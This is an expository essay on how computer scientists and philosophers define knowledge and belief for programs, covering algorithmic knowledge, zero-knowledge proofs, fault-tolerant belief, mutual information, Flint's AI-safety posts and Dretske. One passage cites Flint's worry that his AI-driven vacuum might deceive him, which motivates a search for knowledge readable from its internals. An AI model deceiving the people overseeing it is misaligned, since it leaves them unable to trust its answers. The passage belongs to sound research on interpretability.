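The awareness account works less well when the agent has the concepts but cannot do the calculation, because it doesn't explain why "89 is a factor" is missing from the list of sentences the agent is aware of. Halpern and Pucella prove that if the list may contain anything, the only law of knowledge left from S5 is that what a program knows is true.

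Changing what an agent is aware of also leaves probabilities unchanged. Suppose Alice cannot tell whether some large number is prime and puts the chance at one in three. If the number is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so its probability of being prime is 1. Removing "the number is prime" from Alice's list takes away her explicit knowledge, but the probability is still 1, not one in three.

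An older proposal, which Veikko Rantala developed after a suggestion by Hintikka, adds logically impossible worlds, such as one where 8633 is prime. Someone who cannot rule out this world does not know that 8633 has a factor of 89, and we can give the world a probability. This fits Alice's state of mind better, since she thinks the number might or might not be prime.

The analyst then has to decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a rough description of the situation and removing only the worlds that fail a simple test. If Alice cares about ten large numbers, the rough description allows any combination of them to be prime, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, worlds. Only one of these is really possible. Each time she works out whether one of the numbers is prime, she rules out half of the remaining worlds.

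For the sender of packet 7, adding impossible worlds gives up the main advantage of the information-based definition. The protocol and the network determine which runs the system contains, and 8633 is not prime in any of them, so impossible worlds have to come from somewhere else. Halpern and Pucella regard them as a description of how a situation looks to the agent, but the sender has no such view. The proposal suits people, and perhaps programs that model their surroundings, better than a simple state machine.

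### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern and colleagues instead add the program's own method of computing what it knows. They split its local state into an algorithm A and the remaining data *d*. Given a statement φ and the data, the algorithm always stops and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". Then:

> Program *i* algorithmically knows φ (written X_i φ) in a scenario if and only if its algorithm in that scenario outputs "Yes" when given φ and *i*'s data.

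"No" means that the program does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that it cannot compute whether it knows φ.

The algorithm has to be part of the local state because the existence of a correct algorithm is not enough. For any φ, the program either knows φ or does not, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always output Yes" and "always output No", gives the right answer. But a program that could run either algorithm and had no way to choose between them could not compute whether it knew φ.

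An algorithm is *sound* if it outputs "Yes" only when K_i φ is true and "No" only when K_i φ is false. If a program's algorithm is sound, anything the program knows algorithmically is also information-based knowledge, and therefore true. If the algorithm also never outputs "?", the two kinds of knowledge coincide. If the algorithm is not sound, X_i φ may be true when φ is false, and Halpern and colleagues call this belief. Their definition of soundness relies on K_i φ, so algorithmic knowledge does not replace information-based knowledge, which is still needed to compare what a program can compute with what its information supports.

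The table compares four programs that hold 8633 and have sound algorithms. Each knows all three statements in the information-based sense.

| What the program can do | "The number is odd" | "89 is a factor" | "There is a factor from 2 to 90" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only store the number | ? | ? | ? |
| Check the last digit | Yes | ? | ? |
| Divide once per question | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Divide as often as necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

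These programs have the same data but different algorithms, while people can differ in both. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an expert blackjack player, who remembers cards from earlier rounds and also has a better method for deciding whether to draw another.

The definition explains where the list of statements a program is aware of might come from. We can call a program aware of φ if its algorithm outputs "Yes" or "No" when given φ. For a sound algorithm, algorithmic knowledge is then exactly what Fagin and Halpern called explicit knowledge, which means that the program knows φ implicitly and is aware of it. Konolige's agents also fit the definition, as long as their derivations always end. An agent's base set is part of its data, and its rules of inference determine its algorithm.

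But the definition depends on how the analyst words the question. The program that divides once per question can confirm that 89 is a factor because the question contains the number to try, but it could not find 89 for itself. Anyone with a computer could have confirmed the factors of Weis's 270-digit number within a second if a question had contained them. So by the definition, a program able to multiply and compare numbers knew before September 2026 that these two factors multiplied to give Weis's number. To express that a program cannot factor a number, the analyst has to use questions that do not give away the answer, such as whether the number has a factor from 2 to some limit. A program that could always answer these questions could find the smaller factor of Weis's number by halving the range about 450 times.

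### What engineers mean by "know"

Halpern and colleagues also conclude that when designers talk about what a machine knows, they often have an algorithmic notion in mind rather than an information-based one. Suppose that A keeps sending a message to B until it knows that B has received it. Before B's acknowledgement arrives, A might receive a message from a third machine, C, that C could have sent only after B had received A's message. A then knows, in the information-based sense, that B has received it. But A's program normally tests only for the acknowledgement, so A keeps sending, and the designer would say that A does not yet know.

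This limits what the information-based definition captures. "Once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived" is true on both readings, but "the sender does not know until it receives the acknowledgement" may be true only on the algorithmic one. The information-based reading explains why the sender can safely delete its copy, and the algorithmic reading explains when it will do so. An engineer who asks whether the sender could delete the copy earlier needs both, because the answer depends on whether deletion becomes safe before the sender does it.

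The same applies to knowledge-based programs, whose designer has to replace each test of K_i φ with something a computer can run. Halpern and colleagues propose replacing each K_i with X_i. The algorithm then has to give a definite answer only to the tests in the program, and only in the local states where the program reaches them.

Algorithmic knowledge is also a natural way to describe attackers. In a standard model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983, an attacker can split a message into its parts and decrypt a message if she has the key, but has no other way to get at its contents. Suppose that Eve has one key, *k*. She intercepts a message encrypted with a second key, and another message that contains the second key and is encrypted with *k*. Her algorithm uses *k* to get the second key, then uses the second key to decrypt the first message. It therefore outputs "Yes" when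 asked whether she has the contents of both. Without *k*, it can get nothing from either message.

A proof that Eve cannot learn a secret in this model depends on the assumption that she cannot break the encryption. Halpern and colleagues observed in 1994 that the crucial uncertainty in cryptography is about which algorithm an opponent has. The announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI is an example of that uncertainty. Halpern and Pucella suggest that an analyst who has no idea which algorithm Eve uses may be better off modeling Eve's awareness. The analyst can include some scenarios in which Eve is aware of the message's contents and some in which she is not, and assign probabilities to them.

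Algorithmic knowledge has its own drawbacks. Unless the algorithm is restricted, algorithmic knowledge obeys no interesting laws, so an analyst can no longer prove things about knowledge in general. There may also be several ways to divide a local state into algorithm and data. A secret key, for example, can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. The algorithm also has to finish within one step of the run, so the analyst must spread a longer calculation over several local states.

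Some useful algorithms make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer. These algorithms are not sound, but their answers are more than guesses. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) treat the answers as evidence, whose strength depends on how likely the algorithm is to be wrong.

### Limited resources and zero-knowledge proofs

Algorithmic knowledge depends on which algorithm a program has. Cryptographers usually want a stronger guarantee that covers every attacker with limited time. In 1988 Moses proposed a notion of resource-bounded knowledge, which roughly counts as knowledge only what an agent could compute within given limits. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a forerunner of their own notion.

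A definition of when a program knows the factors of its number has to require a single algorithm that works for numbers of every length, and limit how fast its running time may grow with the length. It isn't enough that some fast and sound algorithm would output the factors, because such an algorithm exists for any particular number. For 8633 it is "if the number is 8633, output 89 and 97; otherwise output '?'". The same trick works for a number with thousands of digits, although nobody may be able to write the algorithm down.

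The usual limit is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. No published method factors numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. But a limit on growth does not determine how hard any one number is to factor. Weis factored his 270-digit number with existing software and a lot of hardware, which did not change how the difficulty grows with length. Resource-bounded knowledge is therefore more useful for proving general theorems about encryption than for deciding whether a particular attacker can read a particular message.

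It is well suited to zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without giving away anything else. For example, 100² is 10,000, which leaves a remainder of 1367 when divided by 8633. Paula wants to convince Victor that she has a number whose square leaves this remainder, but she does not want him to learn the number. With 8633, Victor could find one by trial and error. With a very long number in its place, finding one is as hard as factoring that number. In each round:

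1. Paula picks a random number, say 300, and sends Victor the remainder of its square, 3670.
2. Victor tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Paula sends him 300, and he checks that its square leaves a remainder of 3670.
4. If it lands tails, she sends him the remainder of 300 × 100, which is 4101. He checks that 4101² leaves the same remainder as 3670 × 1367. Both leave 1117.

If Paula could answer both questions about the same 3670, she could calculate her secret number from the two answers. So if she has no such number and no way to find one, she can prepare for heads or tails but not both, and Victor catches her half the time. After 20 rounds, her chance of having fooled him is less than one in a million.

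Victor learns nothing he can use to find the secret number, because he could have produced the same kind of record by himself. He tosses the coin first. For heads, he picks any number and writes down the remainder of its square as Paula's first message. For tails, he picks any number as her answer and works backwards to a first message that passes the check. These made-up records look exactly like records of real rounds, so he could calculate from them anything he could calculate from a real conversation with Paula.

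Information-based knowledge cannot express what the zero-knowledge proof achieves. Victor has had 8633 and 1367 from the start, so in this sense he has always known that the square of 100 leaves remainder 1367 when divided by 8633. His information-based knowledge of the arithmetic would not change if Paula told him "100", and it would not change during the proof either. The two cases differ only in what Victor can compute afterwards.

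Halpern, Moses and Tuttle therefore extended Moses's resource-bounded notion to zero-knowledge proofs in 1988. They say their framework includes probability as well as knowledge. The example requires probability because Victor cannot distinguish scenarios in which Paula is honest from those in which she has no secret number and guesses all 20 coin tosses correctly. However many rounds they play, he never knows, in the strict sense, that she has the number. He only has very strong evidence that she does.

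## Belief and error without a mind

Like Victor, programs often act on information that falls short of knowledge and is sometimes wrong. The definition of K_i φ does not cover such errors, because nothing can know a falsehood.

Suppose a thermostat's sensor is outdoors, where the heating cannot affect it, and it is cold there 30% of the time. One sensor in 100 is stuck on "cold" from the day it leaves the factory, and the rest are always right. If we check 10,000 of these thermostats at random moments, it will be cold outside for about 3,000 of them, and all of those will read "cold". It will be warm outside for the other 7,000, but about 70 of them have stuck sensors and will also read "cold". So when a thermostat reads "cold", the probability that it is cold outside is 3,000/3,070, or about 97.7%.

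The thermostat does not know that it is cold, because its reading is the same in the other 70 cases. A longer memory would sometimes help. A stuck sensor, unlike one that can err by one degree, never reads "warm", so a thermostat that remembers a single "warm" reading knows that its sensor works. But a thermostat whose view is only the current reading never knows that it is cold.

The thermostat does know that *either it is cold or the sensor is stuck*. This is true in all 3,070 cases, including the 70 in which an engineer would say the thermostat is wrong. Everything the thermostat knows is true, even if a stuck sensor makes it heat the house on a warm day.

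This makes information-based knowledge seem unlike belief. Someone who believes that it is cold outside is mistaken if it is warm, but the thermostat's state, described this way, cannot be mistaken. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to allow for error, each of which needs something beyond the runs and local states, such as an assumption or a ranking of scenarios.

### False beliefs that nothing contradicts

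In the broadest proposal, by Halpern and Moses, an analyst may assign each processor any set of "believed" facts that depends only on the processor's history. They call such an assignment an epistemic interpretation. For example, the analyst can assign the thermostat the belief that it is cold whenever the thermostat reads "cold", and this belief is then false in the 70 cases.

The analyst supplies all the beliefs, with almost no restrictions. The definition would also allow a thermostat that reads "cold" to believe that the room is warm, or that it is both cold and warm. This freedom suited Halpern and Moses, who wanted to prove that common knowledge is unattainable under any reasonable way of ascribing knowledge. But under this definition, nothing about the thermostat determines which beliefs the analyst should ascribe to it, so its "error" may only reflect the analyst's choice.

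Halpern and Moses also define a stricter condition, internal knowledge consistency. A way of assigning beliefs meets it if, within the full set of runs, there is a smaller set such that:

- everything the processors believe is true throughout the smaller set;
- any history that a processor can have in the full set, it can also have in the smaller one.

The second condition ensures that no processor ever receives information that rules out the smaller set.

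For the thermostat, let the smaller set contain the runs in which the sensor works. In those runs it is always cold when the thermostat reads "cold". A stuck sensor always reads "cold", and so would a working sensor if the cold never ended. If the weather can stay cold indefinitely, both conditions hold, and the thermostat will never record anything that contradicts its belief. But if every year has at least one warm day, only a stuck sensor can give a full year of "cold" readings, and the second condition fails.

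Halpern and Moses had in mind protocols that proceed in phases. The machines may move from one phase to the next at slightly different moments, but no machine receives a message out of phase. An analyst can then often pretend that the machines all move at once, and under suitable conditions the machines can safely act as if they had common knowledge.

The pretence is harmless there because the small differences in timing do not affect the features of the protocol that the analyst cares about. The thermostat's false belief is also consistent with everything it will ever record, yet the house overheats. Internal knowledge consistency guarantees that a processor will never record anything that contradicts its false belief, but whether that belief does any damage depends on the task.

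### Knowledge that depends on an assumption

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, reverse the order and define belief in terms of knowledge. In the simplest version, the analyst fixes an assumption α, and then:

> Program *i* believes φ under the assumption α if and only if K_i (α implies φ).

Let α be "the sensor works". In every scenario in which the thermostat reads "cold", it is cold if the sensor works. The thermostat therefore believes that it is cold, and in the 70 cases this belief is false. If the assumption is true, every belief based on it is also true, because the program knows that the assumption implies what it believes. So every false belief rests on a false assumption, and we can explain the error by identifying that assumption.

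The definition covers what follows from the assumption α, but not how the agent arrived at it, as Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*. If α were "it is warm", the thermostat would believe that it is warm whatever temperature it read.

The thermostat's task gives a reason to prefer the assumption "the sensor works". Suppose the designer requires the heating to come on only when it is cold. The thermostat never knows that it is cold, so by the Knowledge of Preconditions principle it could never turn the heating on. A more realistic requirement, which makes an exception for broken sensors, is that a thermostat *with a working sensor* turns the heating on only when it is cold. By the argument behind the same principle, a thermostat that meets this requirement and turns the heating on believes that it is cold, under the assumption that its sensor works.

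Researchers now use the same definition for networks in which no machine can know that an event took place, because any machine may have recorded events that never happened. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) proves that, in systems without a shared clock, a machine also cannot learn that it is working correctly. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) therefore defines a machine's belief in φ as K_i (*i* is correct implies φ). *Communication Modalities* treats this kind of belief, which is weaker than knowledge, as the precondition for action where faults are possible.

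A machine that receives a message with the content φ can conclude only that, if the sender is correct, the sender believes φ. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) shows how the receiver can come to believe φ too. A single faulty machine makes a chain of messages unreliable. But if at most *f* machines can be faulty and the report arrives through *f* + 1 chains that have no machine in common, at least one chain contains only correct machines. The receiver still believes φ rather than knows it, because it may be faulty itself and may never have received the messages.

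The definition fails when a program can tell that its assumption is false. Suppose we put an identical second sensor next to the first, and let α be "both sensors work". If one reads "cold" and the other "warm", α is false in every scenario that fits the readings. "α implies φ" is then true for any φ, so the thermostat believes that it is cold, that it is warm, and every other statement. The same would happen to a machine that knew it was faulty, and *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) notes that a machine can sometimes know this. Moses and Shoham offer variants of their definition that handle this case.

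### Ranking the scenarios

Friedman and Halpern avoid the problem by ranking scenarios by plausibility. In their account, a program believes φ if it knows that φ is more plausible than its negation. If there are finitely many scenarios, this usually means that φ is true in all the most plausible ones that fit the program's local state. When those are exactly the scenarios in which α is true, the program has the same beliefs as under Moses and Shoham's definition.

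Suppose scenarios with fewer stuck sensors are more plausible. If both sensors read "cold", the most plausible scenarios have no stuck sensor, and the thermostat believes that it is cold. If only the second reads "warm", at least one sensor must be stuck. The most plausible scenarios then have one stuck sensor and warm weather, so the thermostat believes that it is warm and does not believe that it is cold.

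Friedman and Halpern's main example is a program that looks for faults in an adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, the circuit should output 2, but it outputs 1. A fault in one particular gate would explain this, and so would faults in either of two pairs of other gates. A program that ranks explanations by the number of faults, fewest first, believes that the single gate is broken.

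Now suppose that the designer does not know how the gates' failure rates compare. One explanation then counts as more plausible than another only if it involves only some of the other's faults and no additional ones. None of the three explanations meets this condition, so the program believes only that one of them is right. The two programs have the same information about the circuit but different beliefs, because they rank the explanations differently.

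A surprising test result can overturn these beliefs. The first program drops any of its most plausible explanations that don't fit a new result. If none of them fit, it moves on to explanations with more faults.

Friedman and Halpern prove that, under mild conditions, such beliefs obey almost the same laws as knowledge in S5. A program believes the consequences of its beliefs, and it knows what it believes and what it does not. The only difference is that knowledge must be true, whereas belief satisfies only the weaker law that a program never believes a contradiction.

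These beliefs are more cautious than many human ones, more like good bets than certainties. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, describes a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday, and who has no idea that there is something she does not know. Our thermostat believes that it is cold, but it also knows that it does not know this, because it cannot rule out a stuck sensor.

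According to Friedman and Halpern, the logician Frans Voorbraak held that agents cannot distinguish what they believe from what they know, so they believe they know whatever they believe. We can describe a thermostat of this kind with Halpern and Moses's smaller set of runs, by working out all its beliefs as though sensors never stuck. The thermostat then believes that the room is cold and that it knows this.

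Friedman and Halpern admit that the origin of the ranking is a serious problem, since local states do not determine it. They suggest starting with a ranking of whole runs and removing runs as observations rule them out. Somebody still has to supply the initial ranking, but Friedman and Halpern reply that anyone who starts from prior probabilities has to answer a similar question.

An agent may also be unsure which ranking is right. In one example, Alice visits an island where one tribe usually tells the truth and the other usually lies. She meets Bob but does not know his tribe. What he tells her is plausible on one ranking and implausible on the other, so she neither believes nor disbelieves it.

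### Probability

An analyst can sometimes measure probabilities instead of guessing at a ranking. The 97.7% figure is based on a failure rate and a weather record, and anyone with enough data can check both. But a probability, unlike a belief, isn't made false by a single case. When a sensor is stuck on a warm day, it is still true that 97.7% of "cold" readings are right. If one sensor in ten were stuck, the correct figure would be 81%, and if an analyst still said 97.7%, the error would be the analyst's, not the program's.

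Someone has to choose a threshold to derive false beliefs from probabilities. The table compares a program that believes whatever is more than 95% likely with programs that follow the other two definitions.

| Readings | Assuming that all sensors work | Ranking by number of stuck sensors | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold" once | Believes it is cold | Believes it is cold | Believes it is cold (97.7%) |
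| "Cold" on each of five unrelated days, including today | Believes it is cold today | Believes it is cold today | Does not believe it is cold today (43.6%) |
| "Cold" from one sensor, "warm" from another beside it | Believes everything | Believes it is warm | Believes it is warm (100%) |
| "Cold" from each of 100 cities with unrelated weather | Believes all 100 are cold | Believes all 100 are cold | Believes of each city that it is cold (97.7%), but not that all are (10%) |

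A working sensor has only about a 1 in 400 chance of reading "cold" on five unrelated days, but one sensor in 100 is stuck and always reads "cold". After five "cold" readings and no others, the sensor is probably stuck. The ranking doesn't reflect this because it counts faults but not unusual weather. An analyst could treat cold days as implausible too, but would then have to decide how many of them are as implausible as one fault, which is the kind of question people use probabilities to answer.

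The example of the 100 cities shows a weakness in both of the other approaches. Friedman and Halpern point out that a program that uses a threshold can believe two statements without believing that both are true. Their ranking avoids this, but in this example it makes the program believe something that is 90% likely to be false. They show that ranking by the number of faults corresponds to letting the failure rate shrink towards zero, so the ranking suits a few very reliable parts better than 100 sensors of which one in 100 is stuck.

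Probability also makes machines harder to design. In the original theory of situated automata, adding a component to a machine never removes information that another component carries. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a version, developed by Rosenschein and Michal Irani, in which a component's state only needs to make a fact probable. A fact that is very probable given the state of one component may then be very improbable given the states of the others. The probability that it is cold is 97.7% given the thermostat's bit alone, but only 43.6% given the same bit and a log of four earlier "cold" readings.

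Rosenschein and Irani solved this by having the designer assert limits on such probabilities, which they called stable probabilities. Their prototype tool, like Ruler, combined these assertions with a description of the environment to produce a circuit. The designer is responsible for the limits. A designer who asserted that it is at least 95% likely to be cold after any "cold" reading would be wrong about a machine that also kept a log, and the tool could build that mistake into the circuit.

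### Whose mistake is it?

To describe a program as mistaken, an analyst must include scenarios in which it is mistaken. For example, an analyst who forgets that sensors can stick will wrongly say that the thermostat knows it is cold. Including stuck sensors lets the analyst say instead that the thermostat believes it is cold, and that this belief is false when a stuck sensor reads "cold" on a warm day.

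One might object that the mistake still belongs to the analyst, who chose to assume that the sensor works. The thermostat's single bit does not represent this assumption. The same circuit could serve as a device that turns on the heating whenever it is cold *or the sensor is stuck*, and that device would be working perfectly in the 70 cases.

The objection is right about the bit, but people install thermostats to heat houses in cold weather. Given that purpose, the heating is on when it should be off, no matter who is analysing the thermostat. The thermostat is wrong because of the purpose its makers and owners have given it. If we ignore that purpose, the device knows that either it is cold or its sensor is stuck, and it is not wrong about anything.

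A program that diagnoses circuits can hold more of the error in its own state than a thermostat can. Friedman and Halpern treat the ranking as part of the agent's state, which is literally true of a program that stores a failure rate for each gate and uses the rates to decide which gate to replace. Two such programs with the same test results but different stored rates may replace different gates. If one replaces a good gate because a stored rate is wrong, an engineer can find the false assumption in its memory and correct it. The thermostat has no such entry, so the engineer has to replace its sensor.

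## Whether everything that carries information knows something

People can call a thermostat wrong because it has a job to do. The wall it hangs on has no job involving temperature, but the definition of information-based knowledge applies to the wall too. Suppose the wall expands with each degree, so its length differs at each of the room's seven possible temperatures. If we take its length as its local state, only one temperature fits each state. Under this definition, the wall always knows the exact temperature, while the thermostat knows only whether the temperature is below 19 degrees.

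Logical omniscience made the definition look too generous about which facts a program knows. The wall makes it look too generous about what can know anything at all:

1. By the definition, anything whose states are correlated with its surroundings knows something about them.
2. Rocks, walls and wires have such states.
3. So by the definition, rocks, walls and wires know something.
4. In fact they know nothing.
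5. So the definition is too weak.

Halpern, Moses and their co-authors do not accept the fourth step for wires, which they count among the agents in *Introduction and Overview*. To find out whether the output of a rain-sensing circuit is reliable, a designer has to ask what each wire carries. Nobody has a similar reason to ask what the wall knows, which makes the statement about the wall pointless but not false. The statement would become useful if someone fixed a gauge to the wall and used the wall as a thermometer.

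### Average information and certainty

The first step is wrong as it stands, because a correlation can be strong without ruling anything out. The usual measure of correlation in the mathematical theory of communication is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

> I(T; B) = H(T) − H(T | B)

Here T is the temperature and B is the thermostat's bit. H(T) is the uncertainty about the temperature before anyone reads the bit, and H(T | B) is the average uncertainty afterwards. When *n* possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one.

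If the seven temperatures are equally likely, H(T) is log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits. A "cold" reading leaves three possible temperatures, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and a "warm" reading leaves four, with an uncertainty of 2 bits. Since three readings in seven are "cold", the average remaining uncertainty is 3/7 × 1.585 + 4/7 × 2 = 1.822 bits. The mutual information is therefore 2.807 − 1.822 = 0.985 bits.

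The table compares the thermostat with other things that might be in the room. In two of them, a stray electrical pulse occasionally flips the bit, whatever the temperature.

| Thing in the room | Mutual information with the temperature | What its current state lets it know |
|---|---|---|
| Wall with a different length at each degree | 2.81 bits | The exact temperature |
| Accurate thermostat | 0.98523 bits | Whether it is below 19 |
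| Thermostat whose bit flips in one reading in a million | 0.98521 bits | Nothing more than that it is 16 to 22 |
| Thermostat whose bit flips in one reading in 20 | 0.70 bits | Nothing more than that it is 16 to 22 |
| Lamp that is on only at 22 degrees | 0.59 bits | Whether it is 22 |

A fault that occurs once in a million readings barely changes the mutual information between the thermostat's reading and the temperature, but it means the thermostat no longer knows anything from its reading. A thermostat that is wrong once in 20 readings has more mutual information with the temperature than the lamp, yet only the lamp's state can rule out some temperatures.

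Something can also know a fact without carrying any mutual information about it, if the fact is true in every scenario. For example, the room is never above 22 degrees, so there is no uncertainty about that for a reading to reduce.

Some measures of information apply to single events rather than averaging over them. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) uses such measures and describes their revival in recent decades. By such a measure, a "cold" reading carries 1.22 bits and a "warm" one 0.81. But a bit that was on only at 20, 21 and 22 degrees would also carry 1.22 bits of information when it was on, and the fact would be different, so the number of bits does not determine which fact a reading carries.

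The objection still holds if we weaken its first step to say that anything whose state rules out some possibility about its surroundings knows something about them. A real wall may not know the temperature, because humidity also affects its length. But if its surface is dry, it knows that the room was not full of water a second ago. The definition ascribes some knowledge to almost everything, though much less than the number of correlations in the world would suggest.

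### Flint's search for knowledge in a physical system

We can easily ignore what walls know once we have decided which parts of a system to treat as programs. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on AI safety, tried to do without that decision. He asked what it would mean, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a closed physical system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside.

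Flint had a practical reason for asking. In the comments on the first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he explains that he would like to find out whether his robot vacuum cleaner had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. He could not rely on its answers or the bets it would make if it might deceive him, so he wanted a definition of knowledge that he could apply directly to its internals.

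Flint first considered whether knowledge accumulates where part of a system comes to resemble the rest, as a map resembles a coastline, but a map stored as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline. Mutual information avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the map is encoded. Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find an object and records its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's final state will vary with the object's location, however the computer stores that location.

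But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case. Each photon may change the case slightly, by exciting an electron or breaking a chemical bond, so the case also carries information about where the object is. If knowledge is measured by the information carried, the case might know as much as the computer.

Another problem is that everything has perfect mutual information with itself, which makes even a rock a perfect record of itself. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws a circuit diagram should count as learning about itself, but its mutual information with itself equals its entropy whether or not it draws the diagram. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information must also be useful and accessible.

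The information-based definition sets a stricter test for the case than mutual information does. Heat and light from other sources also leave marks on the case. If they could have left it in exactly the same state with the object somewhere else, the case does not know where the object is. One commenter noted that such interference can also reduce mutual information, and compared it to a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random bit. The result alone carries no information about the message.

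The definition implies that the rock knows its own state, as everything trivially does, because only scenarios in which it has that state count. But if an analyst takes the computer's local state to be just the contents of its memory, the computer learns about its processor when it stores the diagram.

### Digital states and effects on action

Flint next proposed counting only digital states, to exclude the marks on the case. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, the fourth post in the series, defines a digital abstraction layer as a way of grouping a system's detailed configurations so that the current group is enough to predict the next. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in very many ways, but a computer's next step depends only on whether each cell is "high" or "low". On this proposal, knowledge is mutual information between a region's digital states and the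 detailed state of the whole system. Taken literally, this would exclude even our thermostat, because its next reading depends on the room, not its present reading. A computer with a camera has the same problem, so the definition would need to allow for input.

Flint's own counterexample is a recorder that stores every image from a camera. It carries at least as much information as a computer that turns the same images into a model of its surroundings. Flint would be only mildly concerned to learn that his vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, but much more concerned if it was deriving models of human psychology from that data. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference, because computation adds no new observations. Information-based knowledge has the same limitation, so a program gains none by factoring 8633.

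The proposal does not solve the problem of self-knowledge either. A commenter pointed out, and Flint agreed, that a computer's detailed state determines its digital state, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the digital state. Filling the memory with coin-toss results could increase this entropy as much as filling it with a circuit diagram.

Flint's next post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), is about how knowledge affects behaviour. In one example, a computer searches for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At the start, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. Just before transmitting, it will succeed only if the satellite is at the location the computer has identified. As the computer gains knowledge, it commits itself to one way the world might be.

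Flint proposed to measure accumulated knowledge by how much worse something performs after a "kidnapping" into a new environment than it would have if it had been there all along. Imagine a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its route through a right turn. If we freeze the world as the go-kart enters the turn and replace the right turn with a left one, it will take the left turn worse than if it had approached a left turn normally. A simpler go-kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, will do equally well either way, even if it also records everything on a hard drive.

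Our one-bit thermostat shows no accumulated knowledge on this test, because it responds to a new room as soon as it takes a reading. But a thermostat that tracks the possible temperatures may do badly. If we move it from a room at 18 degrees to one at 22, its first "warm" reading will leave 19 as the only possibility. The test therefore detects information retained from the past but misses a state that guides action only in the present.

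Flint rejected the test because of the case of a ship that maps a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so the test detects no knowledge. But anyone on board could have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thought it strange to deny that the map was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

### Replies from Flint's readers

Some readers accepted that rocks can have knowledge. In the comments on the first post, duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge and that all Flint's counterexamples are cases of it. What a rock knows depends on how closely the analyst chooses to look at it. At the level of its particles, it might hold a record of human affairs, but at the scale we can see, it holds information about little more than its rough composition and largest fractures.

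Flint answered that he wanted to know what an AI system could act on. The reader then separately defined *actionable* knowledge as knowledge represented simply enough that an agent with access to the representation could act on it without much difficulty. A computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of its observations would have knowledge but could not act on it, because hashes are scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse.

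A commenter on the post about mutual information proposed a broader plan, starting with "knowledge is just mutual information" and building more complicated kinds of knowledge from there. One of these is know-how, in such a thin sense that a screw knows how to fit a threaded hole. Under this plan, information is accessible for a goal if it makes something better at achieving that goal. An event in the night might slightly rearrange some of a sleeper's cells, but this information would not help the sleeper do anything. Flint was sympathetic to starting simply, but pointed out that the plan still needed a definition of a goal.

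Other readers doubted that the physical state of one region could settle the matter. Chris_Leong argued that particles represent a fact only under some interpretation. Flint replied by asking whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary space rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts that any intelligent species could decode. Charlie Steiner's comment about the sunken ship gives a plausible answer. We call the ship's map knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to someone, and to tell whether this one is, we have to consider who might read it. The difference between the artefact and the rock can likewise be objective and still depend on things outside the two objects, such as who might read them.

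Legibility is hard to quantify. Chloe Thompson suggested comparing the shortest program that produces a fact from nothing with the shortest one that produces it from the object. She soon withdrew the suggestion, because a short program can still take far too long to run.

### Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske had addressed these questions in a book in 1981, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He wanted an objective notion of information that did not presuppose minds, and then an explanation of what a mind adds. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises his definition, which amounts to this:

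> A signal carries the information that φ if and only if φ has probability 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that prior knowledge alone.

Suppose that every possible scenario has a probability above zero, and that the receiver knows in advance only which scenarios are possible. The first half of the definition is then equivalent to K_i φ. The second half excludes facts that are true in every scenario. The thermostat's "cold" therefore carries the information that the room is below 19 degrees, but nothing carries the information that the room is never above 22.

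Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty. With a threshold of 90%, a signal could carry two facts separately but not together, a weakness that thresholds for belief share. Information could also be lost along a chain of reliable links: if two links were each 91% reliable and their errors were independent, the chain would be only about 83% reliable, which is below the threshold. And knowing that a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones isn't enough to know that a ball drawn at random from it is red.

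Dretske answers the usual worry that nothing is ever certain by saying that a voltmeter carries information only against a background of stable conditions, such as a spring that keeps its elasticity. He calls these channel conditions and sets the probability of their failure at zero. If we count every logical possibility, he writes, "then everything is noise". He admits that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is partly pragmatic. An analyst makes the same choice when deciding which faults a system's runs may contain.

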